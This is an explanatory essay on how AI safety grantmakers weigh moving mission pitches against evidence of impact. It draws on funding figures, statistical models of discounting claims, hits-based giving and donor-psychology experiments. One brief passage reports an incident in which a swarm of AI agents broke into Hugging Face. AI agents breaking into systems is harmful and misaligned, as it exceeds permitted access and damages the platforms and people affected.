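# Inspirational framing versus demonstrated efficacy in choosing AI safety interventions

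## Who chooses AI safety interventions, and what counts as showing that one works

AI safety is the work of reducing the risk that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. It includes technical research, training for new researchers, public campaigns and policy advocacy. Outside the AI companies, much of this work depends on philanthropic grants. An *intervention* is any funded activity of this kind, including a company's own safety policy. Funders mostly choose among interventions without trials that show which ones work, and organisations seeking money often appeal to their mission and the stakes. It is unclear how much these appeals influence funders' choices, or whether they make those choices worse.

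In a hypothetical example, a funder has $1 million and two applicants. One wants to run a public campaign about the danger of human extinction from AI. Its founder left a well-paid job to start it, speaks well, and shows a short film that leaves the funder close to tears. The other runs a twelve-week course for software engineers who want to move into AI safety research. Its application is mostly a spreadsheet of who took the course, what it cost, and where each graduate was working a year later.

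The campaign's pitch relies on *inspirational framing*, which means presenting a project through its mission, stakes, story or emotional force rather than through evidence of its effects. Much of such a pitch is usually a *mission narrative*, the story an organisation tells about why it exists and how its work changes the future. *Demonstrated efficacy* is evidence that an intervention changed an outcome compared with what would have happened without it.

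Inspirational framing and demonstrated efficacy are separate scales. A better speaker could make the course more inspiring without changing its graduates' careers, and the campaign could commission a careful study of its effects and keep its film. A project can also be high on both scales or, like a dull proposal with no data, low on both. A low score for demonstrated efficacy does not mean that a project fails, and the campaign may work very well even though nobody has checked its effects.

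### What the spreadsheet can and cannot show

Suppose 60 of the course's last 100 graduates had AI safety jobs a year later. To know what the course achieved, the funder needs to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the course. People who apply for such a course already want to change careers, so some might have found these jobs anyway. If 45 of the 60 would have, the course made a difference to 15 people, and crediting it with all 60 overstates its effect fourfold.

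Researchers can't observe the same people both with and without a programme, so they look for a similar group to compare them with. In a *randomised trial*, the organisers might take 200 qualified applicants for 100 places and draw lots. Because chance alone decides who gets in, the two groups should be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else that might affect their careers. If 60 of those admitted and 45 of those turned away have jobs a year later, the best estimate of the effect is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 point to about 29.

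A funder can use the same numbers to estimate *cost-effectiveness*, or how much of an outcome each dollar buys. If $1 million pays for 100 places, each additional person in the field costs about $67,000, with a confidence interval from $35,000 to $750,000. A single trial of an ordinary course would leave the funder with that much uncertainty, but it would still be far better evidence than most applicants can offer.

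Even a perfect trial of the course would measure only how many people got jobs in AI safety. Jobs are a *proxy outcome*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal of lower risk. The 15 extra people might do important research, but they might also repeat what others have done or take posts that equally good candidates would have filled. The campaign's proxies include viewing time, signatures and shifts in opinion polls, and most of them are less directly connected to lower risk than jobs are.

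To get from a proxy to the goal, a funder has to rely on a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to its goal. The campaign's chain might have six steps: people watch the film, some of them grow worried, those people write to their representatives, lawmakers pass a bill, AI companies change how they build or release their systems, and the change makes a catastrophe less likely. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 12% of the time. The campaign could test the early steps by showing the film in some randomly chosen cities and polling people there and elsewhere, but it could not test the later steps this way because there is only one legislature and one bill. The course is *field-building*, work that brings people into AI safety and trains them. Its chain looks shorter but ends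 with the same untested step, making a catastrophe less likely.

### Why the real outcome is so hard to measure

The field worries most about a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI systems or someone uses them to kill on an enormous scale. This has not happened, so funders have no rate to compare before and after a grant. If the campaign cut the chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade from 10% to 9.9%, many funders would consider that an excellent return on $1 million, but they couldn't observe the reduction. The chance of a safe decade would be 90.1% if the campaign worked and 90% if it did nothing, so a safe decade would be almost no evidence that the campaign worked.

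Delayed results make this worse, because grants come up for renewal after a year or two, whereas a graduate's research may matter only for systems not yet built. Failure may also be irreversible. Aviation regulators learn from crashes and change the rules, but nobody could correct the method after human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Smaller incidents give researchers something to study. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had received $36 million the previous November from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure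 "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". His claim is plausible, but it concerns only whether the organisation would exist without that funding. It is harder to establish whether Redwood's analysis made later AI systems any safer.

Funders cannot be sure whether an intervention will help or do harm. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, draws on conversations with grantmakers who regretted some grants that they thought had done harm. Coefficient is the charity's main funder. The grantmakers' examples included advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. The campaign could also do harm, which would be worse than wasting money.

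Coefficient's methods differ between causes for much the same reason. In global health and wellbeing, according to 80,000 Hours, it looks for grants in which each dollar does at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. It does not use that multiplier for AI safety, where grantmakers rely far more on judgement.

Some of the existing evidence is private. After two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe. One public example in the essay is MATS, a research training programme that began with five fellows and now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Like the count of 60 graduates in the spreadsheet, that figure is a proxy. It is impressive, but without a comparison group it cannot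 show how many of those alumni would be in the field anyway.

### Who decides in late 2026

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles. This was a low-confidence estimate made in about 20 minutes, so it is useful mainly as an order of magnitude.

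Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest of the funders. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that over $400 million of the total went to AI safety. It plans to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026.

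Several smaller funders work alongside it:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and offers some part-time grantmaking roles.
- The Long-Term Future Fund considers applications all year round, for AI safety and for other work aimed at the far future.
- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and has an AI programme of its own.
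- Manifund runs a website on which donors back projects in public view. It also maintains Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outgrow all of them. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued its 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion. That looks low, because OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion by December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which would make the stake worth about $325 billion. Only part of the foundation's spending will go to AI safety as most of the field understands it. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers the safety of AI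 models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation expects to spend over $1 billion across its programmes within a year, and $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead.

Employees of AI companies are the newest group choosing AI safety interventions. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches their donations of shares (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Most of these employees have never worked as grantmakers.

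### How much money is coming

Berger told Smith that new AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American giving, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The estimate, from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, covers every cause from global health to animal welfare. The model assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public and that the new donors spend 10% of their assets each year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly called the estimate a projection and not a commitment.

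Half of the condition has been met. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) described the initial public offering as the largest in history. OpenAI has not listed. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported in September that its listing had been delayed, and by 1 December EconoTimes gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date.

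Nor has the listing released much money yet. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, went through the commitments one by one:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, and has given no timetable for spending them.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares from the company. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days.
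- The seven co-founders have promised 80% of their own holdings, or $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

The fund, the employees' pledges and the match together came to about $156 billion at the share price of 19 November, and $144 billion two trading days later. Nobody has said how much of this money will go to AI safety. According to Olson, the only possible use Anthropic has named for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The company intends to keep much of its safety research in-house. Still, if 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient plans to spend on the field in 2026.

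### Why the choice matters more as the money grows

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient plans to spend more than a hundred times that in 2026 alone. Divided among 30 to 60 grantmakers, $1 billion is $17 million to $33 million each, so one grantmaker may now direct more in a year than the whole field received in 2017. If that person is too easily persuaded by a good film, or by a tidy spreadsheet with no comparison group, the mistake will recur across dozens of grants.

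More money makes the choice easier because a rich funder can back both the campaign and the course, but it does less to ease shortages of attention and talent. 80,000 Hours and Hazell both report that a shortage of grantmakers limits how much funders give, and that good proposals wait or fail because nobody has time to examine them. Both were recruiting people into grantmaking when they wrote, but their account fits the numbers. When grantmakers are this short of time, reviewing a project because its story is exciting leaves them fewer hours to review others. A harmful campaign can also do more damage with $50 million than with $1 million.

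Waiting for strong evidence also causes delay. A proper trial of the course would take more than a year, and 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money could already take years to spend while highly capable AI approaches. A funder who expects the decisive period to come soon has a reason to act on weak evidence.

Many of the new donors will be choosing for the first time, and one case already suggests how they respond to an appeal. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, reported that a viral technology podcast raised $40 million for farmed animals. The gifts may have been excellent, since a persuasive case can also be sound, but the total is more than four times what all donors gave to AI safety in 2017.

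## Why an appealing case and a working programme can come apart

A funder reading an application sees the applicant's claims and has to guess what the project will achieve. Some applicants exaggerate, and honest ones can be wrong. Statisticians have a standard method for making a best guess from an unreliable claim, which helps explain why sensible funders can disagree about the campaign and the course in the earlier example.

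### From a claim to a best estimate

Suppose the funder can place every project on a single scale of value. The method uses five numbers:

- *m* is the average value of projects in the field.
- *v* is the variance of value across those projects, a measure of how widely they differ.
- *x* is the value the applicant claims.
- *b* is the part of the claim due to rhetoric, such as a moving film or promotional words like "revolutionary".
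- *s²* is the error variance, a measure of how far honest estimates of this kind tend to miss.

A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so an error variance of 25 means that estimates typically miss by about 5 points. If values and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the errors have nothing to do with the values, then:

best estimate = m + (x − b − m) · v/(v + s²)

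The funder subtracts the part of a project's claimed benefit that comes from rhetoric, calculates how far the rest exceeds the field's average, and believes only a fraction of that difference. The fraction is v/(v + s²), where v is the variance in projects' true benefits and s² is the variance of the estimation error. It rises from near 0 towards 1 as projects differ more and estimates become more accurate.

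Suppose the campaign is pitch A, with a claimed value of 10 based on thin evidence (s² = 25), and the course is programme B, with a value of 3 measured in a careful study (s² = 1, b = 0). The average project has a value of 1.

| Assumptions | Pitch A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects differ little (v = 1), no rhetoric | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| Projects differ widely (v = 25), no rhetoric | 5.5 | 2.9 |
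| Projects differ widely (v = 25), 6 points of A's claim are rhetoric | 2.5 | 2.9 |

In the first row, the funder believes only 1/26 of A's nine-point gap, and B wins. In the second, the funder believes half of it, and A wins easily. The third row has the same wide differences between projects as the second, but rhetoric accounts for most of A's claim, so B wins again. Without rhetoric, A overtakes B once v passes about 5.9. When v is 25, B wins if a little over 5 points of A's claim are rhetoric.

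Two funders can agree about the quality of the evidence and still choose differently because they disagree about how much projects vary in value or how much of a pitch is salesmanship. Much of the dispute between people who demand evidence and people who back bold projects is about these two estimates, which are both guesses in AI safety.

Other fields give a rough idea of how widely projects differ in effectiveness. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd collected cost-effectiveness data on health, education, social policy and climate. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Todd thought the data overstated the differences a donor could exploit, and put the best measurable interventions at 3 to 10 times the mean. The figure most relevant to AI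 safety, which also has the least data behind it, is Todd's guess that including projects whose effects nobody can measure in advance would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10.

### Choosing the best-looking project

Errors do more damage when a funder ranks many applications and picks the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The option with the highest estimate is likely to have a favourable error, so on average it will be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely due to error.

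The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stressed that choosing the option with the highest estimate is not necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the top-ranked project is still the best bet, and the mistake is to take its estimate at face value. When reliability varies, the ranking itself goes wrong. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a funder choosing among 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" projects. True effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million in both groups, but estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for grounded projects and 200 for speculative ones.

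In ten thousand simulated runs, a speculative project looked best 93% of the time, but it was usually the wrong choice. The best-looking grounded project saved nearly twice as many lives on average as the best-looking speculative one. The formula above gives 80% weight to a grounded estimate and 20% to a speculative one. With these weights, the simulated funder picked a grounded project 90% of the time and chose correctly in about three quarters of runs.

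This result assumes that true value varies equally widely in both groups. If true value also varied four times as widely among speculative projects, both kinds of estimate would deserve the same 80%, and the best-looking speculative project would on average be four times as good as its grounded rival. When errors are four times as large for speculative projects, their true value needs to vary only about one and a half times as widely for the top pick in each group to be equally good. When errors are twenty times as large, it needs to vary about three times as widely. Todd's guess of 2 to 10 is comfortably above the first threshold but might fall below the second. One commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried about this kind of comparison because uncertainty about the value of AI safety research is much larger than uncertainty about the short-term benefits of giving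 poor people cash.

The true values of projects, or the errors in estimating them, may also follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal one. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* pointed out that if the best project is 10 standard deviations better than the mean, normally distributed error will hardly affect the estimate of its value. But Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, proved that if errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true values, selecting ever more strictly on the measure eventually yields projects no better than average. Claims about enormous stakes seem prone to such errors, because one wrong probability in a chain of guesses can inflate the answer a thousandfold. The proof assumes that errors are independent of true value. A critic replied that this is implausible when someone is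 manipulating the judge, and a skilled pitch can come close to manipulation.

### Applicants who know what the funder rewards

A funder could easily correct for exaggeration if every applicant exaggerated by the same amount. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models applicants who differ both in true quality and in their ability to game the measure used to judge them. In the model, the more heavily the decision depends on the measure, the more the skilled gamers inflate it, and the less it reveals about quality.

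Their remedy is to commit in advance to giving the measure less weight than it will later seem to deserve. In their illustration, a naive decision-maker starts with a weight of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to the applicants' behaviour until it matches the data, at 0.7. Decisions would be more accurate at about 0.6, even though the data would then appear to justify 0.75. A funder who follows this advice has to resist trusting pitches more once they become more honest.

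Measured results can be gamed in the same way. If the course's organisers know that the funder counts jobs, they can admit people who already have job offers, so programme B's b may not be zero. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) modelled a backer who watches a noisy performance measure that the people running the project can secretly inflate. In their model, expected performance often spikes just before the backer pulls out.

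Frankel and Kartik note that a signal can remain informative despite manipulation if better applicants can send it more easily than worse ones. A moving film doesn't meet this condition, because a weak campaign can make one about as easily as a strong campaign can. The campaign founder's decision to leave a well-paid job is a better signal, since someone who privately doubted the project would find that harder to do. It is evidence that the founder is sincere, though sincere founders can be wrong about what works.

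An extravagant claim can count against a project. Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagined a reader of many trials who does not know how noisy each one is. Project quality averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Under Neyman's assumptions, a result of about 2.8 gives the reader's highest estimate of true quality, which is only 0.57. Larger results lower the estimate because they make it more likely that the trial was unreliable. The turning point depends on the noise the reader expects, but the same reasoning applies to a funder who hears that $1 million could save humanity.

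### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to philanthropy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Karnofsky criticised donors who multiplied several rough guesses and gave wherever the product was highest. Some of them argued that preventing human extinction must be the best cause because the stakes would justify "any imaginable probability of success".

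The argument has three premises. Rough estimates contain large errors, even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. Donors already know something from experience about how much good an action usually does. And probability theory requires them to combine that knowledge with the new estimate, weighting each by its reliability. Donors should therefore often prefer an action with strong evidence of a large benefit to one with weak evidence of a far larger benefit. In Karnofsky's example, most people would sensibly trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5.

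In extreme cases, the discount can be very strong. Suppose a donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The donor's best estimate is then X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. The discount should therefore grow with the claim. A donor who reasons that a claim would be worth acting on even if it were 99.99% likely to be wrong is applying a fixed discount instead.

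Karnofsky added that if donors reward the highest estimate regardless of its basis, charities have a strong incentive to advertise their most promising programme and keep quiet about details that might lower their estimate.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the rival group Giving What We Can, accepted the principle in a comment but objected to how Karnofsky framed and applied it. Ord pointed out that a donor can still maximise expected value, as long as the calculation includes the adjustment. He also denied that a normal or log-normal distribution fits the extreme cases. If he is right, the discount on extravagant claims may be much smaller.

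Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5%. The donor should then start by expecting to pay about $260 per life if the middle 95% of charities differed tenfold in cost-effectiveness, or $4,500 if they differed ten-thousandfold.

Karnofsky thought that donors could rarely write such a prior down and should usually rely on intuition, but he admitted that gut feeling "can be an excuse for going with what one wants to believe". This is a serious weakness when a pitch is inspirational, because the pitch influences the same intuition that is supposed to discount it. One protection is an explicit discount, which a funder can choose before meeting the applicant. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the estimate comes almost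 entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Any such number will be rough, and titotal warned that a badly chosen correction could make the estimates worse.

### The case for hits-based giving

By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and defending *hits-based giving*, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Open Philanthropy said it would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

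The case begins with expected value, by which a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It also holds that, historically, a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy has done. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, which many credit with saving over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists are also well placed to take such risks because they need neither profits nor voters' approval. Finally, good evidence is expensive to produce, so other funders have probably already found any idea that has it.

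Open Philanthropy concluded that it should not require strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement before making a grant. This position fits the same formula as the 2011 argument, although it looks like a reversal. In hits-based giving, funders assume that projects differ very widely in value, and they try to reduce their errors by studying a field deeply or relying on someone who has. Open Philanthropy warned against projects that seem "superficially exciting" and lack other backers, because other funders may have rejected them for good reasons. It wanted to follow the excitement of exceptionally well-informed people, so its approach does not support a generalist who backs the campaign because of the film.

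#### Does funding only the measurable exclude the best projects?

Requiring demonstrated efficacy probably does exclude some grants that would have succeeded. No trial could have shown in advance that a particular line of research would produce the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its examples of success might be survivors from a much larger number of failures, but argued that the donors would have been on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists in their fields. That limits the number of donors to count, but each may have made many failed grants.

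These projects exist, but a funder still has to find them. In *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, Todd guessed that a careful hits-based approach within a field could achieve about 10 times as much, with a range of 3 to 100. If the true figure is near the top of that range, a strict demand for evidence sacrifices a great deal of impact. If it is near the bottom, a well-measured programme could easily be the better choice.

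The argument excuses a lack of evidence at the start of a project, when evidence may be impossible to get, but not a failure to collect easily available evidence along the way. For instance, the campaign could still test its film on viewers.

#### Can "hits" excuse any failure?

One failure is weak evidence about a funder who expected nine failures in ten, but a long run of failures is strong evidence. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of being a hit, the chance of no hits is 12% after 20 grants and about 0.5% after 50. If each grant has only a 1% chance, the chance of no hits after 100 grants is still 37%. The funder therefore has to state the expected hit rate, and what would count as a hit, before the results come in. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

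The current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, includes some of this discipline. Staff forecast the odds that grants will succeed and track those forecasts over time, and the organisation says it does not fund projects when it cannot tell what success would look like. It also suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

It lists among its hits early support for David Baker's work on protein design, which helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024, and campaigns that won cage-free commitments from over 2,700 companies. Its disappointments include research on gene drives against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, most of which never led to funding. A funder's own list of successes is weak evidence about its overall record, but naming failures makes the list more credible. All three hits it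 describes in detail lie outside AI safety, where a funder might wait decades to recognise a hit.

The comparison with venture capital also fails when projects can do harm. An investor in a failed company loses only the investment. *Our grantmaking process*, a statement by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, makes this point and names two dangers: speeding up AI progress and making dangerous AI look safe. Outside AI safety, Todd found that about 70 of some 370 American social policies, or 19%, left people worse off, and a few did far more harm than the rest.

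The possibility of causing harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. Suppose the risky grant keeps its 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths but also has a 10% chance of causing 3,000. Its expected value drops from 500 lives saved to 200, and the safe grant is now much better.

### When appeal is part of how a project works

Appeal can lead a funder to misjudge a project, but it can also help the project succeed. An organisation with an inspiring mission may recruit better staff for less money, keep them through years without visible results and persuade other donors to contribute. Public campaigns depend on appeal directly, because their purpose is to move people.

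Coefficient Giving acts on this view when it connects promising grantees with communications specialists. It also increased its support for the movement to build more housing in American cities after early activists proved "unexpectedly credible and influential". The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's team, while working at another fund, paid for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety when other funders doubted the value of popular communication. The team now considers that one of its better grants and says that Miles has reached hundreds of thousands of new people. Audience size is a proxy outcome, but dull videos would probably not have reached that many people.

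Funders can also influence applicants. Open Philanthropy found that showing interest in a cause, including a willingness to fund it, strongly affected which projects it could find.

An appealing film can both exaggerate a project's value and add to it, and the model can account for both effects. The funder subtracts the exaggeration, b. If the ability to inspire makes a certain kind of project more valuable, the funder should also start from a higher average, m, for projects of that kind. In the last row of the table, pitch A's estimate was 2.5 after the funder removed 6 points of rhetoric. Suppose the funder has good reason to think that inspiring campaigns are worth 2 points more than the average project because they attract staff and money. The starting average becomes 3, and A's estimate rises to 3.5, above programme B's 2.9.

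A funder needs evidence from outside the pitch to justify raising m, such as how many qualified people applied for the campaign's last vacancy or how long its staff stay. The funder also needs to estimate where money from other donors would otherwise have gone. If the campaign raises $2 million and $1.5 million of it would otherwise have gone to equally good AI safety projects, its appeal brought the field only $500,000.

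A pitch can also be a sample of the work. If a film brings the funder close to tears, it may well move other viewers, which is some evidence for one early step in the campaign's theory of change. But even if that step were certain, the chance that all six steps hold would rise only from about 12% to 17%, because the film's power is not evidence that lawmakers will pass a bill or that companies will obey it. An equally moving film about the course would be even weaker evidence that the course works, since its results depend on its teaching.

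Appeal increases a project's effect whether the project is helpful or harmful. If a campaign film's message would provoke a political backlash, a more appealing film would provoke a larger one. A funder therefore needs some confidence that the plan would help before treating its appeal as an advantage. One practical way to gain that confidence is to judge a plain written summary of the plan before watching the film.

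## How appeal and evidence sway donors, officials and grant reviewers

A funder who wants to discount a moving pitch needs to know roughly how much such pitches sway people. Psychologists and economists have tested this on ordinary donors, and a few have tested how officials use evidence. Other researchers have used the records of large science funders to look for links between applicants' wording and funding decisions. None of them studied AI safety funders, and one of the best-known findings has replicated poorly.

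### One child or millions of people

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) studied the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to people described by numbers. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read about her. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. In the first study, which had 121 participants, half also read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

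| Average gift out of $5 | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |

Rokia's story raised more than twice as much as the statistics. The lesson removed nearly all of that difference by reducing gifts to Rokia, while gifts in response to the statistics barely changed.

Three more studies followed. One, with 99 people, found no sign that the wording of the lesson had hinted at a right answer. In another, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 when shown Rokia alone, $1.14 when shown the statistics alone, and $1.43 when shown both. In the last, 165 people either did arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before deciding what to give. Those who did arithmetic gave Rokia less than those who described their feelings, but the choice of exercise made no difference to gifts to the statistical victims.

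Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating it for a crowd. If so, encouraging donors to think harder might lead them to give less instead of giving better. Small and colleagues suggested that appeals built on one person could be a second-best solution, since donors might give less without them, even though such appeals send money to the wrong places.

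Later evidence for the basic effect is poor. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and marks it as failed. In the first of the original studies, whether people saw Rokia or the statistics explained about 6% of the variation in gifts. Maier and colleagues estimated 0.0%, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound was 0.3%.

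Other studies have also found that identifying a victim has little or no effect on helping. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and put the correlation at 0.002. Another team repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Among 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people were willing to give.

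Those 1,835 people imagined having $5 to give, whereas the people in the Rokia studies had real dollar bills. Experiments published in 2022 give some support to the claim about deliberation, since deliberating reduced people's overall willingness to help. Still, the average effect of showing donors one face is probably far smaller than the $1.66 gap in the first study. A campaign film combines a face with music and argument, so these experiments don't rule out a large effect on a funder, but they give much less reason to expect one than their fame suggests.

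### Adding scientific evidence to a fundraising letter

The Rokia studies compared two ways of describing need, and neither description included evidence that the charity's work succeeded. Karlan and Wood (2014), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, tested such evidence on a much larger scale with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supports small loans and business training for poor women. Researchers had already run a randomised trial of its programme in Peru, so the charity had results to advertise.

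In June 2007 the charity wrote to 16,889 past donors. The standard insert told the story of Sebastiana, a widow in the high Andes with nine children, who had received a $64 loan and some training. It ended with her hope of buying a little land to pass on to them. A third of the donors, chosen at random, received the same story with a different last paragraph, which cited studies using "rigorous scientific methodologies". (Half of the comparison group got no insert at all, and Karlan and Wood adjusted for this.)

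In October 2008 the charity wrote to 17,784 donors, many of whom had received the earlier mailing, about a mother of five called Rita. This time two thirds of the letters included evidence, in more detail than before. In these letters the charity said that women offered the programme in Peru had 16% higher profits than other women, and 27% higher in bad months, and that the researchers had used a method routine in medicine. It named Yale University as the source in half of them. Across the two mailings, the charity sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 people.

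On average, the evidence made no detectable difference. About 17% of the letters brought in a gift within five months, and the estimated effect of the evidence on that rate was 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +1.3. The effect on the amount given was harder to estimate precisely because a few very large gifts distort the averages, but it was not statistically significant either.

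The effect of the evidence depended on how much donors had given before. Each doubling of a donor's previous gift raised the effect on the chance of giving by about 1.5 percentage points. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, from the research centre J-PAL, reports that donors who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more when they received the evidence, compared with an average of $92.17 without it. Smaller donors became 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, from a baseline of 27.5%. The pattern was strongest among people who had given within the past year, perhaps because they were more likely to open the letter.

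This finding about large and small donors is less secure than the finding of no average effect. Karlan and Wood randomized which letter each donor received, but large donors may also have responded differently because they were richer, better educated or more attentive. The study adjusted for average income and education in each donor's neighbourhood, which is a rough substitute for data on the donors themselves. When Karlan and Wood split the donors into four groups by the size of their last gift, the evidence had no statistically significant effect in any single group.

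The evidence in the letters replaced part of the story, so the experiment can't show whether small donors disliked the evidence or the loss of the paragraph about Sebastiana's children. A letter with both the evidence and the full story might do better than either version did.

### Altruism and warm glow

Karlan and Wood explain the difference between donors with a model in which people give for two reasons. One is altruism, which here means caring about what the gift achieves. The other is *warm glow*, the satisfaction of giving itself, whatever the gift achieves. A donor with income *y* who gives an amount *g* has a total satisfaction of:

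U = (y − g) + β · A(γg) + (1 − β) · e · W(g)

- *β* is the weight of altruism in the donor's motives, from 0 to 1.
- *γ* is how effective the donor believes the charity to be.
- *e* is the donor's emotional connection to the charity.
- *A* is the satisfaction from the good done, and *W* is the satisfaction from giving. Both grow with the gift, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

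Evidence in a letter raises *γ*, but it may also lower *e* if a dry paragraph distracts from a touching one. Suppose, for illustration, that both kinds of satisfaction grow with the square root of their input. A pure altruist who would have given $100 and now thinks the charity 20% more effective will give $120. A pure warm-glow donor who would have given $25 does not care about effectiveness, and will give about $20 if the drier letter weakens their emotional connection by 10%. Under other assumptions about *W*, a donor whose connection weakens enough will stop giving, which would fit the drop in the number of small donors who gave.

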